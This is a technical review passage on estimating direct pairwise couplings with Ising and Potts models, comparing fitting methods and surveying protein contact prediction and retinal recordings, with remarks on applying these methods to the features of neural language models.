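Couplings rank the same in both codings, so the list of strongest links does not change, but the fields change meaning. In the 0/1 coding, a component's field is its log-odds of being on when all the others are off, which is a natural baseline for features that are rarely active. In the ±1 coding, the log-odds are $2h_i$ when the influences of the other components cancel out.

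The coding also matters when the fitted model is used to predict the effect of an intervention. Haslbeck and colleagues simulated ten fully connected variables with zero fields and strengthened all the couplings. In the 0/1 coding, more variables turned on. In the plus-or-minus-one coding, the average number that were on stayed at five, but the variables increasingly turned on or off together. The results differ because converting between the codings makes each 0/1 field depend on the couplings, so changing the couplings "with the fields held fixed" means something different in each coding. We cannot tell which prediction is right from any amount of observational data, because the two models fit equally well. Psychologists had concluded from a 0/1 model that densely connected networks of psychiatric symptoms lead to more active symptoms, but this conclusion depends on the coding.

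### Boltzmann learning

Boltzmann learning follows the guess-and-adjust approach literally. At each step it changes every coupling in proportion to the gap between the data and the model,

$$J_{ij}\leftarrow J_{ij}+\epsilon\big(\langle s_is_j\rangle_{\text{data}}-\langle s_is_j\rangle_{\text{model}}\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small step size, and it adjusts the fields in the same way using the single averages. If two components match more often in the data than in the model, their coupling goes up. The likelihood has no false peaks, so the procedure leads to the single best solution if one exists. There is none with finite parameters if, for example, a component never turns on in the data, since its field then goes to minus infinity.

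If an Ising model generated the data, the resulting estimates are consistent, meaning they converge to the true parameters as the number of observations grows. No other consistent estimator has a smaller average squared error in large samples. But computing the model average $\langle s_is_j\rangle_{\text{model}}$ requires summing over $2^N$ patterns at every step. For larger systems, researchers estimate this average by simulating random patterns from the current model. Broderick and colleagues fitted 40 neurons this way in tens of minutes, while a simpler version had taken many days. They reused each batch of simulated patterns over several steps and skipped most of the terms in the 0/1 coding, which are zero because neurons are mostly silent.

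### Mean-field inversion

Mean-field inversion avoids simulation by replacing the fluctuating influence of a component's neighbours with its average. Component $i$ then satisfies

$$m_i=\tanh\Big(h_i+\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}m_j\Big),$$

or equivalently $h_i=\operatorname{artanh}m_i-\sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}m_j$. In any Ising model, the amount by which a small change in $h_j$ shifts $m_i$ equals the covariance $C_{ij}$. The inverse matrix therefore describes how $h_i$ depends on $m_j$, and differentiating the formula for $h_i$ gives

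$$J_{ij}=-(C^{-1})_{ij}\qquad(i\neq j).$$

This is the precision matrix of the preceding section with its sign reversed, so it also needs a full-rank covariance matrix and is sensitive to noise, as Ekeberg, Lövkvist and colleagues note in *Improved contact prediction in proteins* (2013). Computing it takes about $N^3$ operations, which is feasible for thousands of components.

More data cannot remove the error in the mean-field assumption itself. With the exact correlations of the chain,

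$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.76&0.58\\0.76&1&0.76\\0.58&0.76&1\end{pmatrix},$$

mean-field inversion gives zero for A and C, which is right, but 1.81 for each real link, where the truth is 1. For components with zero averages on a graph without loops, a formula called the Bethe–Peierls reconstruction corrects the error exactly: $\tfrac12\operatorname{arsinh}(2\times1.81)=1$. On graphs with loops it is only an approximation.

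The error can be much larger for rare components. Suppose two components are each on for 2% of tokens and are on together for 1%. With no other components in the model, the odds ratio gives the exact coupling, $\tfrac14\ln 97$, or about 1.14. The mean-field estimate is 8.2. If the two components are instead never on together, the maximum-likelihood coupling is minus infinity, but the mean-field estimate is only −0.26. So mean-field inversion greatly overestimates the coupling between rare components that co-occur and nearly misses mutual exclusion. This is a serious problem for SAE features because they are mostly off, and Bhalla and colleagues expect features that divide up a single concept to exclude each other.

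### Pseudolikelihood

The statistician Julian Besag introduced pseudolikelihood in 1974. It replaces the probability of a whole pattern with the probability of each component's state given all the others. To find this probability for component $i$, compare a pattern in which $i$ is on with the same pattern in which $i$ is off. Both probabilities contain $Z$ and all the terms that do not involve $i$, so these cancel in the ratio:

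$$\ln\frac{p(s_i=+1\mid\text{rest})}{p(s_i=-1\mid\text{rest})}=2\Big(h_i+\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}s_j\Big).$$

The log-odds of $i$ being on are a linear function of the other components' states, so this is a logistic regression model with intercept $2h_i$ and coefficients $2J_{ij}$. In the chain, A's log-odds are $2s_B$. Regardless of C's state, A is on with probability 0.88 when B is on and 0.12 when B is off. In a regression of A on B and C, C's coefficient therefore approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

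The pseudolikelihood estimate maximises the sum of all these regressions' log-likelihoods,

$$\sum_i\frac1M\sum_{\mu=1}^M\ln p\big(s_i^{\mu}\mid\text{rest}^{\mu}\big),$$

where $\mu$ runs over the $M$ observed patterns. The computation goes through the patterns that actually occurred instead of all $2^N$ possible ones. One pass over a million tokens for 32,768 features takes roughly $10^{15}$ operations, or far fewer if the features are mostly off and the program skips the zeros.

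Pseudolikelihood can avoid computing $Z$ with little loss because it uses the full activity patterns, which contain higher-order correlations as well as the single and pairwise averages. This extra information makes the problem easier. Maximum likelihood needs only the averages, but finding the couplings from them alone is computationally intractable in general, as Vuffray, Misra and colleagues (2016) explain in *Interaction Screening*.

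The estimates are consistent because the conditional probabilities of an Ising model are exactly logistic, and logistic regression converges to the true coefficients as the sample grows if its model is correct. Hyvärinen published a proof in 2006, according to *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019). *Near Universal Consistency of the Maximum Pseudolikelihood Estimator for Discrete Models* (2017) extends the result to a much wider class of discrete models. Nguyen and Wood (2014), in *Asymptotic Normality of the Maximum Pseudolikelihood Estimator for Fully Visible Boltzmann Machines*, prove that the errors become Gaussian in large samples, so researchers can compute confidence intervals for the couplings. These results assume independent observations, but neighbouring tokens are not independent.

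Nguyen and colleagues compared the main methods on simulated data with known couplings. With 64 components, all coupled to each other, and 15,000 observations, pseudolikelihood beat every other approximate method at every coupling strength they tried. When couplings were strong, more data reduced its error but not the errors of the other approximations. In smaller systems, where exact maximum likelihood was feasible, pseudolikelihood did equally well. These tests favour pseudolikelihood in one respect, because an Ising model generated all the data.

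As in neighbourhood selection, the two regressions for a pair can disagree. Here the usual solution is to average their two estimates of the coupling. The alternative is to maximise the whole sum with one shared value per pair, which turns $N$ small problems into one large one. Ekeberg and colleagues used shared values for proteins, where each position has 21 states instead of two.

With limited data, the estimates can also be much too large. Decelle and Ricci-Tersenghi (2013), in *A pseudo-likelihood decimation algorithm improving the inference of the interaction network*, found that some couplings became huge when a component and its neighbours almost always matched. Usually only one of a pair's two estimates became huge, and using a shared value for both kept most couplings at a reasonable size. Abbara, Kabashima and colleagues (2020), in *Learning performance in inverse Ising problems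 with sparse teacher couplings*, showed that even typical estimates of real couplings are too large when the number of observations is only proportional to the number of components.

### Decimation and interaction screening

Pseudolikelihood almost never sets a coupling to exactly zero unless each regression has a lasso penalty. The penalized version is the on-off counterpart of neighbourhood selection and has the same drawbacks. Vuffray and colleagues add that its guarantee depends on a restrictive condition that is hard to check, and that it fails on some simple graphs with long-range correlations.

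Decelle and Ricci-Tersenghi's decimation method fits all the couplings by pseudolikelihood, sets a small fraction of them, the weakest, to zero, refits the rest and repeats. The pseudolikelihood should barely fall while the removed couplings are spurious, then fall sharply once real ones are removed. The method stops where the pseudolikelihood, plotted against the number of couplings left, is furthest above a straight line joining its values with all couplings and with none.

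One of their tests used a grid of magnets with 30% of the links missing and 4,500 observations. When the couplings were strong, the estimates for real and absent links had no gap between them, so no cut-off could separate them. Decimation recovered the whole graph. It also beat the lasso on four other types of graph, even though they had used the true graph to choose the lasso's penalty.

*Inference of the sparse kinetic Ising model using the decimation method* (Decelle and Zhang, 2015) reports a similar advantage for decimation in the kinetic Ising model, where the exact likelihood is easy to compute because each state depends on the previous one. In an example with 49 variables, the relative error in the couplings was 0.209 for plain maximum likelihood, 0.079 for the lasso followed by a refit, and 0.026 for decimation.

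The drawback is that the model must be fitted repeatedly. With 32,768 features, removing 5% of the remaining couplings at a time takes about 158 rounds to get from all possible pairs down to an average of ten links per feature. *A fast and accurate algorithm for inferring sparse Ising models* (2019) instead proposes starting with no couplings and adding them one at a time.

Interaction screening keeps the idea of one problem per component but replaces the logistic regression. For component $i$, with zero fields, it minimises

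$$\frac1M\sum_{\mu=1}^M\exp\Big(-\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}\,s_i^{\mu}s_j^{\mu}\Big)$$

plus a lasso penalty. At the true couplings, each exponential cancels the factor that ties $i$ to its neighbours in the Ising distribution. In the data weighted by these exponentials, $i$ is therefore uncorrelated with every other component, as if something had screened it off. The chain shows the cancellation. A matches B in 88% of patterns, each with weight $e^{-1}$, and differs from B in 12%, each with weight $e$. Both groups have a total weight of 0.324, so the weighted correlation is zero.

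Vuffray and colleagues prove that interaction screening recovers the graph of any Ising model given enough data, without the condition that the lasso version of pseudolikelihood requires. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the strongest coupling and with the largest number of neighbours. The final step sets to zero any estimated coupling smaller than half the weakest real coupling, whose size a researcher would have to guess. *Optimal structure and parameter learning of Ising models* (2016) reports further tests on simulated graphs and on data from a D-Wave quantum computer.

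| Method | A–B in the chain (truth: 1) | Consistent? | Cost for $N$ components and $M$ observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann learning | 1 | yes | $2^N$ terms per step, or a simulation |
| Mean-field inversion | 1.81 | no | about $N^3$, once the covariances are known |
| Pseudolikelihood | 1 | yes | about $MN^2$ per step |
| Pseudolikelihood with decimation | 1 | yes | as above, with a number of refits that grows as $\log N$ |
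| Interaction screening | 1 | yes | at most about $MN^4$ in theory, about $MN^2$ in practice |

The chain values assume unlimited data and, for interaction screening, a penalty that shrinks to zero. All five methods give zero for A and C.

### Rules that involve three components

Consistency guarantees the right couplings only if an Ising model generated the data. Such a model cannot represent exclusive or (XOR), the standard example. Let A and B be independent and each on half the time, and let C be on when exactly one of them is on. A and B together determine C completely, but C is on half the time whether A is on or off, and likewise for B, so all three pairs are uncorrelated. The maximum-entropy model for these rates has no fields and no couplings, so it gives all eight patterns equal probability even though only four ever occur. Logistic regression of C on A and B gives two coefficients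 of zero, however much data there is.

The same thing happens if the rule is noisy and every pattern has a positive probability. Suppose C follows the rule 90% of the time. A and C then usually match when B is off (log odds ratio 4.39) and usually differ when B is on (log odds ratio −4.39). They are strongly dependent given B, but a pairwise model has a single coupling for both cases, and its best value is zero. Zero couplings therefore indicate conditional independence only to the extent that the pairwise model is accurate.

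A researcher can check for three-way interactions by comparing how often triples of components are on together in the data and in the fitted pairwise model. For example, if A and B are independent and each on half the time, and C is their XOR, the three are never all on, but the model gives that pattern a probability of 1/8. But 32,768 features have about 6 trillion triples, so a researcher can check only a sample. *Network information and connected correlations* shows that a hidden on-off component can produce a three-way interaction among the measured ones, even if all the real interactions are pairwise.

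Holding a common output fixed can create a false dependence between its two inputs even when an Ising model fits exactly. Let A and B again be independent and on half the time, and let C be on 95% of the time when both are on, 5% when one is, and almost never when neither is. If C's log-odds are −9 plus 6 for each input that is on, the three components follow an Ising model whose 0/1 couplings are 6 between C and each input, and −2.95 between A and B. With enough data, every consistent method will find this negative coupling, even though A and B have no effect on each other.

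Larger networks of XOR rules can be easier for a pairwise model to describe. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) gives an example in which such a model misses only $1/(N-2)$ of the structure. But a good description of the statistics may be a poor guide to the mechanism. If a network computes C as A XOR B, and then D as B XOR C, D always equals A. A pairwise model therefore links D only to A, even though the network computed D from B and C.

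## What protein contact prediction shows about direct couplings

Protein scientists have tested direct couplings more thoroughly than anyone else, because they can check the results against measured three-dimensional structures. They fit a model to the sequences of thousands of related proteins, list the most strongly coupled pairs of positions, and see whether the positions in each pair touch. Most of the top pairs usually do, even though protein data violate almost every assumption of the models.

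A protein is a chain of amino acids, drawn from 20 common kinds, that folds into a particular shape. Related proteins in different species keep roughly the same shape even though many of their amino acids differ. Suppose positions 12 and 70 touch in the folded protein, and a positive charge at one attracts a negative charge at the other. A mutation that flips the charge at position 12 makes the protein less stable, but a second mutation that flips the charge at position 70 can restore its stability. The two positions therefore tend to change together over evolutionary time. They may be far apart along the chain, so knowing that they touch helps researchers work out how the chain folds.

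If position 70 also touches position 31, 12 and 31 will correlate without touching. According to *Disentangling Direct from Indirect Co-Evolution of Residues in Protein Alignments*, such chains account for many of the correlated pairs that are far apart in the structure.

### From an alignment to a ranked list

Direct coupling analysis (DCA) starts from a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one row per protein and one column per position. Each entry has 21 possible states, the 20 amino acids plus a gap symbol for positions the protein lacks.

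The sequences are not independent samples, because biologists have sequenced some organisms, such as human pathogens, many times, and the databases contain many near copies. *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families* (Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues, 2011) therefore gives each sequence a weight of $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of sequences more than 80% identical to it, including itself. A hundred near copies of one protein then count about as much as one sequence. The sum of the weights, $M_{\text{eff}}$, is the effective number of sequences, and in the paper's data it was typically a third to a half of the actual number. Thresholds between 70% and 90% gave similar results.

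The model is the Potts model, which extends the Ising model to more than two states:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_L)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(a_i)+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\Big).$$

Here $a_i$ is the amino acid or gap at position $i$, and $L$ is the length of the protein. Each pair of positions has a 21 × 21 table of couplings, 400 of them free. A protein with 100 positions has 4,950 pairs and so nearly two million free couplings, which researchers often estimate from a few thousand sequences.

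All DCA methods therefore regularise heavily. Morcos and colleagues use mean-field inversion, but first add artificial observations spread evenly over all 21 states. They add one for each effective sequence, so half the data in the covariance matrix are artificial. Ekeberg and colleagues use pseudolikelihood with a penalty on the squared couplings. They chose this over a lasso penalty, which would set many weak couplings to exactly zero, because they only wanted to rank the strongest ones.

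To rank the pairs, each table of couplings has to become a single number. Weigt and colleagues used **direct information**. They imagine a protein with only positions $i$ and $j$, keep the fitted couplings between them, and adjust the fields so that each amino acid is as common as in the real data. With $P^{\text{dir}}_{ij}$ as the resulting distribution and $f_i(a)$ as the observed frequency of amino acid $a$ at position $i$,

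$$\mathrm{DI}_{ij}=\sum_{a,b}P^{\text{dir}}_{ij}(a,b)\,\ln\frac{P^{\text{dir}}_{ij}(a,b)}{f_i(a)\,f_j(b)}.$$

Replacing $P^{\text{dir}}_{ij}$ with the observed pair frequencies in the formula for direct information gives the ordinary mutual information, a measure of correlation. In the Ising chain from A to B to C with couplings of 1, the mutual information and direct information between A and B are both 0.33. Between A and C, the mutual information is 0.18 but the direct information is zero.

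Ekeberg and colleagues use the **Frobenius norm**, the square root of the sum of the squared couplings in the table. The norm depends on how the model divides its parameters between fields and couplings, the same ambiguity that separates the 0/1 and plus-or-minus-one codings of the Ising model. So they first shift the couplings to make every row and column of the table sum to zero, which moves as much as possible into the fields and minimizes the norm.

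Then they apply the **average product correction**. With $F_{ij}$ as the norm, the corrected score is

$$S_{ij}=F_{ij}-\frac{F_{i\cdot}\,F_{\cdot j}}{F_{\cdot\cdot}},$$

where a dot stands for an average over positions. The subtracted term is the score to expect from two positions that tend to score highly with everything. For example, let the overall average be 0.3. A pair with a norm of 1.1 whose positions average 0.6 and 0.5 drops to 0.1, because the expected score is 1.0. A pair with a norm of 0.8 whose positions average 0.2 and 0.3 drops only to 0.6, and now ranks higher. Ekeberg, Hartonen and Aurell (2014), in *Fast pseudolikelihood maximization for direct-coupling analysis of protein structure*, tried several alternatives and none did as well, but they could not explain why this form works. It would be risky to copy the correction without thought for a neural network, since it penalises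 any component that really does interact with many others.

Finally, researchers discard pairs within about four positions of each other along the chain, because these usually touch anyway, and keep the highest-ranked pairs that remain.

### Tests against crystal structures

Weigt and colleagues studied how a bacterial sensor kinase, a protein that detects a signal, fits together with a response regulator, a protein that acts on that signal. Bacteria carry many versions of this system, and partners usually sit next to each other in the genome, so the researchers could assemble 2,546 matched pairs. The joined sequences had 212 positions. The researchers analyzed only the 60 positions involved in the strongest correlations, because their approximate message-passing algorithm took four days on one processor even for that many.

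Mutual information picked out 32 pairs of positions across the two proteins. Nine had high direct information, 22 had low, and one was borderline. The team then measured the distances for 408 pairs in a crystal structure of two related proteins bound together. The ten pairs with the highest direct information were all within 6 ångströms of each other (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). In the ranking by mutual information, the second pair was already a false contact, and accuracy soon fell to 30–40%. Ten pairs is a small test, but the result was stable. Using half of the sequences gave almost the same scores as the full set, and reweighting at 80% identity left the same ten pairs at the top.

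Morcos and colleagues ran a much larger test. Mean-field inversion is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than message passing, which let them analyse 131 protein families and compare the results with 856 crystal structures. They counted two positions as touching if any of their atoms were less than 8 ångströms apart. On average, 84% of the top 20 pairs in each family, ranked by direct information, were contacts. Mutual information did 10 to 20 percentage points worse, and the gap grows further down the list. The median number of pairs one could accept before accuracy fell below 70% was 52 for direct information and 5 for mutual information.

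PSICOV, which Jones and colleagues introduced in 2012, applies the graphical lasso to the same problem, using variables that record whether each amino acid is present at each position. It was substantially more precise than the best corrected version of mutual information. In 118 of 150 test proteins, at least half of the top $L/5$ pairs separated by more than 23 positions were real contacts.

Ekeberg and colleagues compared pseudolikelihood with the mean-field method, which had already outperformed mutual information, on 17 protein families in 2013 and later on 28 more. Pseudolikelihood was consistently more accurate. In one family, its top 80 pairs were all contacts, as were 156 of its top 200. Part of the gain came from a new score, the corrected Frobenius norm. When they used the same score with the mean-field method, the gap narrowed, and in several families it vanished. The fitting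 method thus mattered less than simulations had suggested. Refined versions of mean-field inversion also recover couplings better from simulated data, yet Morcos and colleagues found no systematic improvement from one of them on real proteins.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared these methods with their own, clmDCA, in *Predicting protein inter-residue contacts using composite likelihood maximization and deep learning*. clmDCA uses the conditional probability of each pair of positions instead of each single position. The table gives the share of predicted pairs that were real contacts, excluding pairs close together along the chain.

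| Method | 150 PSICOV proteins: top $L/10$ | top $L$ | 85 CASP-11 proteins: top $L/10$ | top $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| PSICOV | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Pseudolikelihood | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| clmDCA | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Pseudolikelihood + deep learning | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| clmDCA + deep learning | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

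Accuracy depends more on the choice of proteins than on which of the four statistical methods is used. The PSICOV proteins had a median of 2,374 non-redundant relatives, and the CASP-11 proteins, from a structure prediction contest, had about 352. Ekeberg, Hartonen and Aurell likewise found, across 148 pairs of families and structures, that accuracy rises with the number of sequences but has no obvious relation to protein length.

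These tests measure whether the strongest couplings are contacts, not whether they include all the contacts. Most pairs of positions that touch have unremarkable scores, and a position where every species has the same amino acid cannot correlate with any other. An absent coupling is therefore poor evidence that two positions do not interact. However, *Statistical investigations of protein residue direct couplings* (Neuwald and Altschul, 2018) confirmed the link between strong couplings and contacts with very high statistical significance in 30 large groups of related proteins.

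### Why discarding small modes loses the contacts

Principal component analysis, a common way to simplify correlated data, keeps the directions in which the data vary most. *From principal component to direct coupling analysis of coevolution in proteins* (Cocco, Monasson and Weigt, 2012) shows that this discards much of the information about contacts.

The directions in which the data vary least dominate the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. If two variables with unit variance correlate at 0.9, the variance is 1.9 in the direction where both rise together and 0.1 in the direction where one rises and the other falls. Inverting the covariance matrix turns these values into 0.53 and 10. In a protein, low-variance directions correspond to combinations of amino acids that evolution avoids. Cocco and colleagues found that many of these directions involve only a few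 positions, which are generally in close contact.

They used this to shrink the model, keeping only the statistically most significant directions at both ends of the spectrum. The smaller model predicted contacts about as well as the full model on large alignments and better on small alignments. Anyone who compresses a network's activations with principal component analysis before estimating couplings may lose the couplings they are looking for.

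### Contacts missing from the reference structure

Some of the strongest couplings join positions that are far apart in the crystal structure. Morcos and colleagues examined these cases and found that several were real interactions missing from the chosen structure.

Many proteins work in groups of identical copies. The bacterial protein NtrC1 forms a ring of seven. Of its top 20 pairs of positions, 17 touched within one copy. In the other three, the positions were more than 10 ångströms apart within a copy, but the first position was within 5 ångströms of the second position in the neighbouring copy. An alignment has only one column for each position, so it cannot distinguish contacts within a copy from contacts between copies.

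Proteins can also change shape. In a family of DNA-binding proteins, all of the top 20 pairs were contacts in one structure, while seven were too far apart in another. All seven involved a single helix that had moved. Ekeberg, Hartonen and Aurell found an even larger difference in another family, where nearly 80% of the top 100 pairs were contacts in one human protein, compared with about 20% in another.

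A third case, in the enzyme FosA, is closer to the problem of hidden variables. Two strongly coupled positions lie more than 14 ångströms apart within one copy of the protein, but the working enzyme consists of two copies, and one position from each touches the same manganese ion. The alignment has no column for the metal, so the model cannot hold it fixed, and its effect appears as a direct coupling.

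Researchers proposed these explanations after seeing the errors, and a search for reasons to excuse an error will sometimes find one by chance. Morcos and colleagues report that, in 21 families, about half of the apparent errors among the top 20 pairs were contacts between copies of the same protein. They had picked those families because they contained such contacts, so the share among all errors is probably lower.

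### Shared ancestry

A more general problem is that related proteins inherit their mutations. If one lineage acquired mutations at positions 5 and 90 early in a family's history, all its descendants start with both. Today's alignment may contain a thousand proteins with the new pair, a thousand with the old pair, and few mixtures, even though the two positions changed together only once and may have no effect on each other.

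Reweighting does not solve this, because the descendants may now differ at more than a fifth of their positions, and then each keeps its full weight. Treating relatives as independent samples can bias the fitted parameters (Rodriguez Horta, Barrat-Charlaix and Weigt, 2019, *Toward Inferring Potts Models for Phylogenetically Correlated Sequence Data*).

Since nobody knows the true couplings of a natural protein, researchers have measured the effect of ancestry with artificial alignments. In *Impact of phylogeny on structural contact inference from protein sequence data*, Dietler, Lupo and Bitbol (2023) simulated evolution with known contacts and adjustable amounts of shared ancestry. Positions that mutated early in the tree produced false contacts, as expected from the example above. Potts models were less affected than covariance or mutual information, with or without corrections for ancestry.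 One likely reason is that an early split leaves traces at many positions, so holding the other positions fixed also partly fixes the lineage.

*Synthetic protein alignments by CCMgen quantify noise in residue-residue contact prediction* compares two sources of error: shared ancestry and the variability of each position. Positions with more varied amino acids get higher scores from sampling noise alone, even when they don't interact with any other position. To measure how much error ancestry adds, the study generated sequences from Potts models fitted to real families, using a star-shaped tree, where every sequence evolves separately from the common ancestor, and a binary tree, where sequences share many branches. Variability caused roughly twice as much noise as ancestry. The average product correction works partly because it removes the effect of variability.

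The most reassuring result comes from *On the effect of phylogenetic correlations in coevolution-based contact prediction in proteins*, which scrambled real alignments to destroy any real coupling while preserving how related the sequences were and how common each amino acid was at each position. DCA still found couplings in the scrambled data, all of them false. None was as large as the strongest couplings in the real data, which occur only between positions in contact, but they were about as large as those of the highest-ranked false contacts. Shared ancestry therefore causes few errors among the top-ranked predictions but may account for many lower down. The same approach would suit language-model data, with documents in place of lineages.

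### Gaps, repeats and partner proteins

Gaps tend to come in long runs, because a protein usually lacks a whole stretch rather than scattered single positions. A Potts model treats the gap as another amino acid and fits these runs with strong couplings between neighbouring gaps. Ekeberg and colleagues discovered this by checking the columns behind suspicious clusters of predictions and then plotting the individual couplings. Those between two gaps were among the largest, especially with mean-field inversion. Leaving gaps out of the score didn't noticeably help. Removing sequences with more than 20% gaps lowered accuracy more often than it raised it, probably because those sequences also contained useful data.

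Some proteins consist of one unit repeated many times. *Capturing coevolutionary signals in repeat proteins* (Espada, Parra and colleagues, 2015) shows that corresponding positions in neighbouring units of these proteins correlate simply because the units resemble each other. This bias appears at a distance of exactly one unit, so it is easy to recognise and correct.

Contacts between different proteins are even harder to predict, because the researcher must also know which proteins pair with each other. Weigt and colleagues could identify the pairs from the genome. For other cases, such as a virus and its host, Avila-Herrera and Pollard (2015) conclude in *Coevolutionary analyses require phylogenetically deep alignments and better null models* that current methods need more diverse sequences and a better estimate of how high scores can get by chance.

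### Do couplings predict function?

Two positions can touch without mattering much to what the protein does. To find out whether they interact functionally, biologists use a double-mutant cycle. They measure the original protein, each of two single mutants, and the double mutant. If $F$ is a measure of function on a logarithmic scale, and the mutations change $a$ to $a'$ and $b$ to $b'$, the interaction is

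$$\varepsilon=F(a',b')-F(a',b)-F(a,b')+F(a,b).$$

If the effects add up, $\varepsilon$ is zero. Suppose one mutation alone lowers $F$ by 2 and the other alone lowers it by 3, but together they lower it by only 1. Then $\varepsilon=-1+2+3=4$, so each mutation largely compensates for the other.

The Potts model makes a definite prediction for this experiment. If we put the logarithm of its probability in place of $F$, the fields and all the couplings to other positions cancel, which leaves

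$$J_{ij}(a',b')-J_{ij}(a',b)-J_{ij}(a,b')+J_{ij}(a,b).$$

A double-mutant cycle is the closest biological counterpart to patching two components of a network, separately and together. It is an imperfect match for the couplings inferred from protein sequences, because the experiment measures one function in one protein, while evolution has selected for everything that matters to the organism across the whole protein family.

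*Coevolution-based inference of amino acid interactions underlying protein function* (Salinas and Ranganathan, 2018) measured thousands of these interactions in several members of the PDZ family, small domains that bind to other proteins. Most pairs of mutations hardly interacted, and the strong interactions formed a sparse, connected network that was similar across the family. Coevolution predicted this pattern well, but the best predictions came from statistical coupling analysis (SCA), not from a method designed to isolate direct couplings. SCA does not try to remove indirect correlations. It gives more weight to correlations at conserved positions, then looks for groups of positions, called sectors, that vary together.

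The two kinds of analysis find different things. Morcos and colleagues report that in the trypsin family of enzymes, 25 of the top 30 pairs from DCA were real contacts, but only eight of them fell within the sectors that SCA had identified. So a method can be excellent at finding direct physical links without being the best guide to the effects of an intervention. One region of one protein family is too little evidence to settle the matter, but it is a reason not to assume that the strongest couplings in a network will produce the largest effects under patching.

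Deep mutational scans test couplings less directly. They measure thousands of mutants of one protein, most with a single change. The Potts model predicts the effect of each change from the field at the mutated position and its couplings to all the other amino acids. Figliuzzi and colleagues (2016) tested this on TEM-1, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The model with couplings explained about 40% more of the variation than one that treated positions separately. Useful information came from positions up to about 20 ångströms away, well beyond any contact. This shows that the couplings are useful as a group, but a sum over a few hundred of them can be accurate even if many of the individual values are wrong.

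Researchers can also generate new sequences from a fitted model and test them. Cocco and colleagues note that many artificial proteins from an early maximum-entropy method folded properly, and that another team used couplings to repair a nonfunctional hybrid protein. *Deploying synthetic coevolution and machine learning to engineer protein-protein interactions* instead reports an experiment that selected interacting pairs from laboratory-made libraries, which have no long evolutionary history to confound the analysis. The pair of positions with the highest mutual information was a known contact, but according to the study, couplings in general may or may not correspond to contacts.

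### Where the method stands now

Learned models have replaced DCA for predicting structures. The change began with networks that corrected DCA's output. Zhang and colleagues trained one on 3,705 proteins with known structures, and it raised the accuracy of their top $L/10$ pairs on the CASP-11 proteins from 0.57 to 0.86. Contacts form characteristic patterns, such as the ladders between neighbouring strands, and a network can learn these from examples, whereas a Potts model contains no information about them. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, takes the alignment itself as input and predicts the whole structure, with no separate step that fits couplings.

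Potts models are still used for other purposes. *adabmDCA 2.0* (2025), which describes a software package for fitting them, cites work on enzyme design and the effects of mutations. *Generative Landscapes and Dynamics to Design Functional Multidomain Artificial Transmembrane Transporters* uses them to design proteins that move molecules across cell membranes.

Couplings also appear in protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden amino acids in single sequences without an alignment. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) extract these couplings with the **categorical Jacobian**. They replace the amino acid at each position with each of the 20 kinds in turn and record how the model's scores change at every other position. This takes 2,000 runs for a protein of 100 positions and gives a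 20 × 20 table for each pair of positions. They then use the Frobenius norm and the average product correction to turn the tables into contact scores. The highest-scoring pairs are often contacts.

This procedure would return the couplings of a Potts model exactly, because changing position $j$ from $b$ to $b'$ shifts the score of amino acid $a$ at position $i$ by $J_{ij}(a,b')-J_{ij}(a,b)$, whatever the other positions contain. In a language model, the shift can depend on the rest of the sequence, so the table describes the model's behaviour around one protein. The table comes from an intervention rather than a statistical fit, but the intervention is on the input, so it doesn't show which internal components carry the effect.

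### Why proteins suited the method

Protein data violate the assumptions that justify reading a coupling as a direct interaction. The family tree is an unmeasured common cause, the Potts model is only an approximation, and there may be hundreds of parameters for every sequence. The strongest couplings still mark contacts, partly because contact prediction requires only a ranking, so even a badly biased estimate can work if the bias leaves the order roughly intact. Predicting a protein's structure also requires only some of its contacts, and some of the predicted contacts can be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues moved from pseudolikelihood to their best combination with deep learning, the accuracy of the top $L$ pairs rose from 0.51 to 0.77, but the number of good structures among the 150 proteins rose only from 77 to 80. Errors matter much more in a map of how a network computes something,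 because one false link can change the explanation.

Crystal structures also gave researchers an independent benchmark. They used it to choose the number of artificial observations, the strength of the penalty and the score itself, keeping whatever found the most contacts. They kept the average product correction on this basis before anyone could explain why it worked. In a language model, patching would have to supply the benchmark, and without one there is no comparable way to choose these settings.

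Protein contacts are sparse because an amino acid has room for only so many neighbours. In the study by Morcos and colleagues, one domain of 274 positions has about 2,300 contacts among 37,401 possible pairs, or roughly 17 per position. Transformer components have no such physical limit on how many others they can interact with.

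## Couplings inferred from neural recordings, and the effect of unobserved neurons

Neuroscientists have fitted the same kinds of model to recordings of neurons, but strong couplings have indicated direct connections much less reliably in neurons than in proteins. Most recordings cover only a tiny fraction of the neurons that influence each other, so many common causes are missing from the data. Strong feedback between neurons can also make the couplings wrong, even when every neuron is recorded.

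### Pairwise models of the retina

In the best-known study, *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, in a salamander retina shown movies of natural scenes. They divided the recording into 20-millisecond bins and counted a cell as on in a bin if it fired at least one spike (a brief electrical pulse).

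The correlations were weak, between −0.02 and 0.1 for 90% of pairs. Even so, a model that treats the cells as independent greatly underestimates how often they fire together. Ten cells fired in the same bin several times a minute, while independent cells would do this about once every three weeks.

The team then fitted Ising models to groups of ten cells. An hour of recording has 180,000 bins and ten cells have only 1,024 patterns, so they could compare each model with the true distribution. They measured the fraction of the correlation structure that the model captured,

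$$\frac{S_1-S_2}{S_1-S},$$

where $S_1$ is the entropy if the cells were independent, $S_2$ the entropy of the pairwise model and $S$ the true entropy. The average was about 90%, and it was over 95% for cortical neurons grown in a dish.

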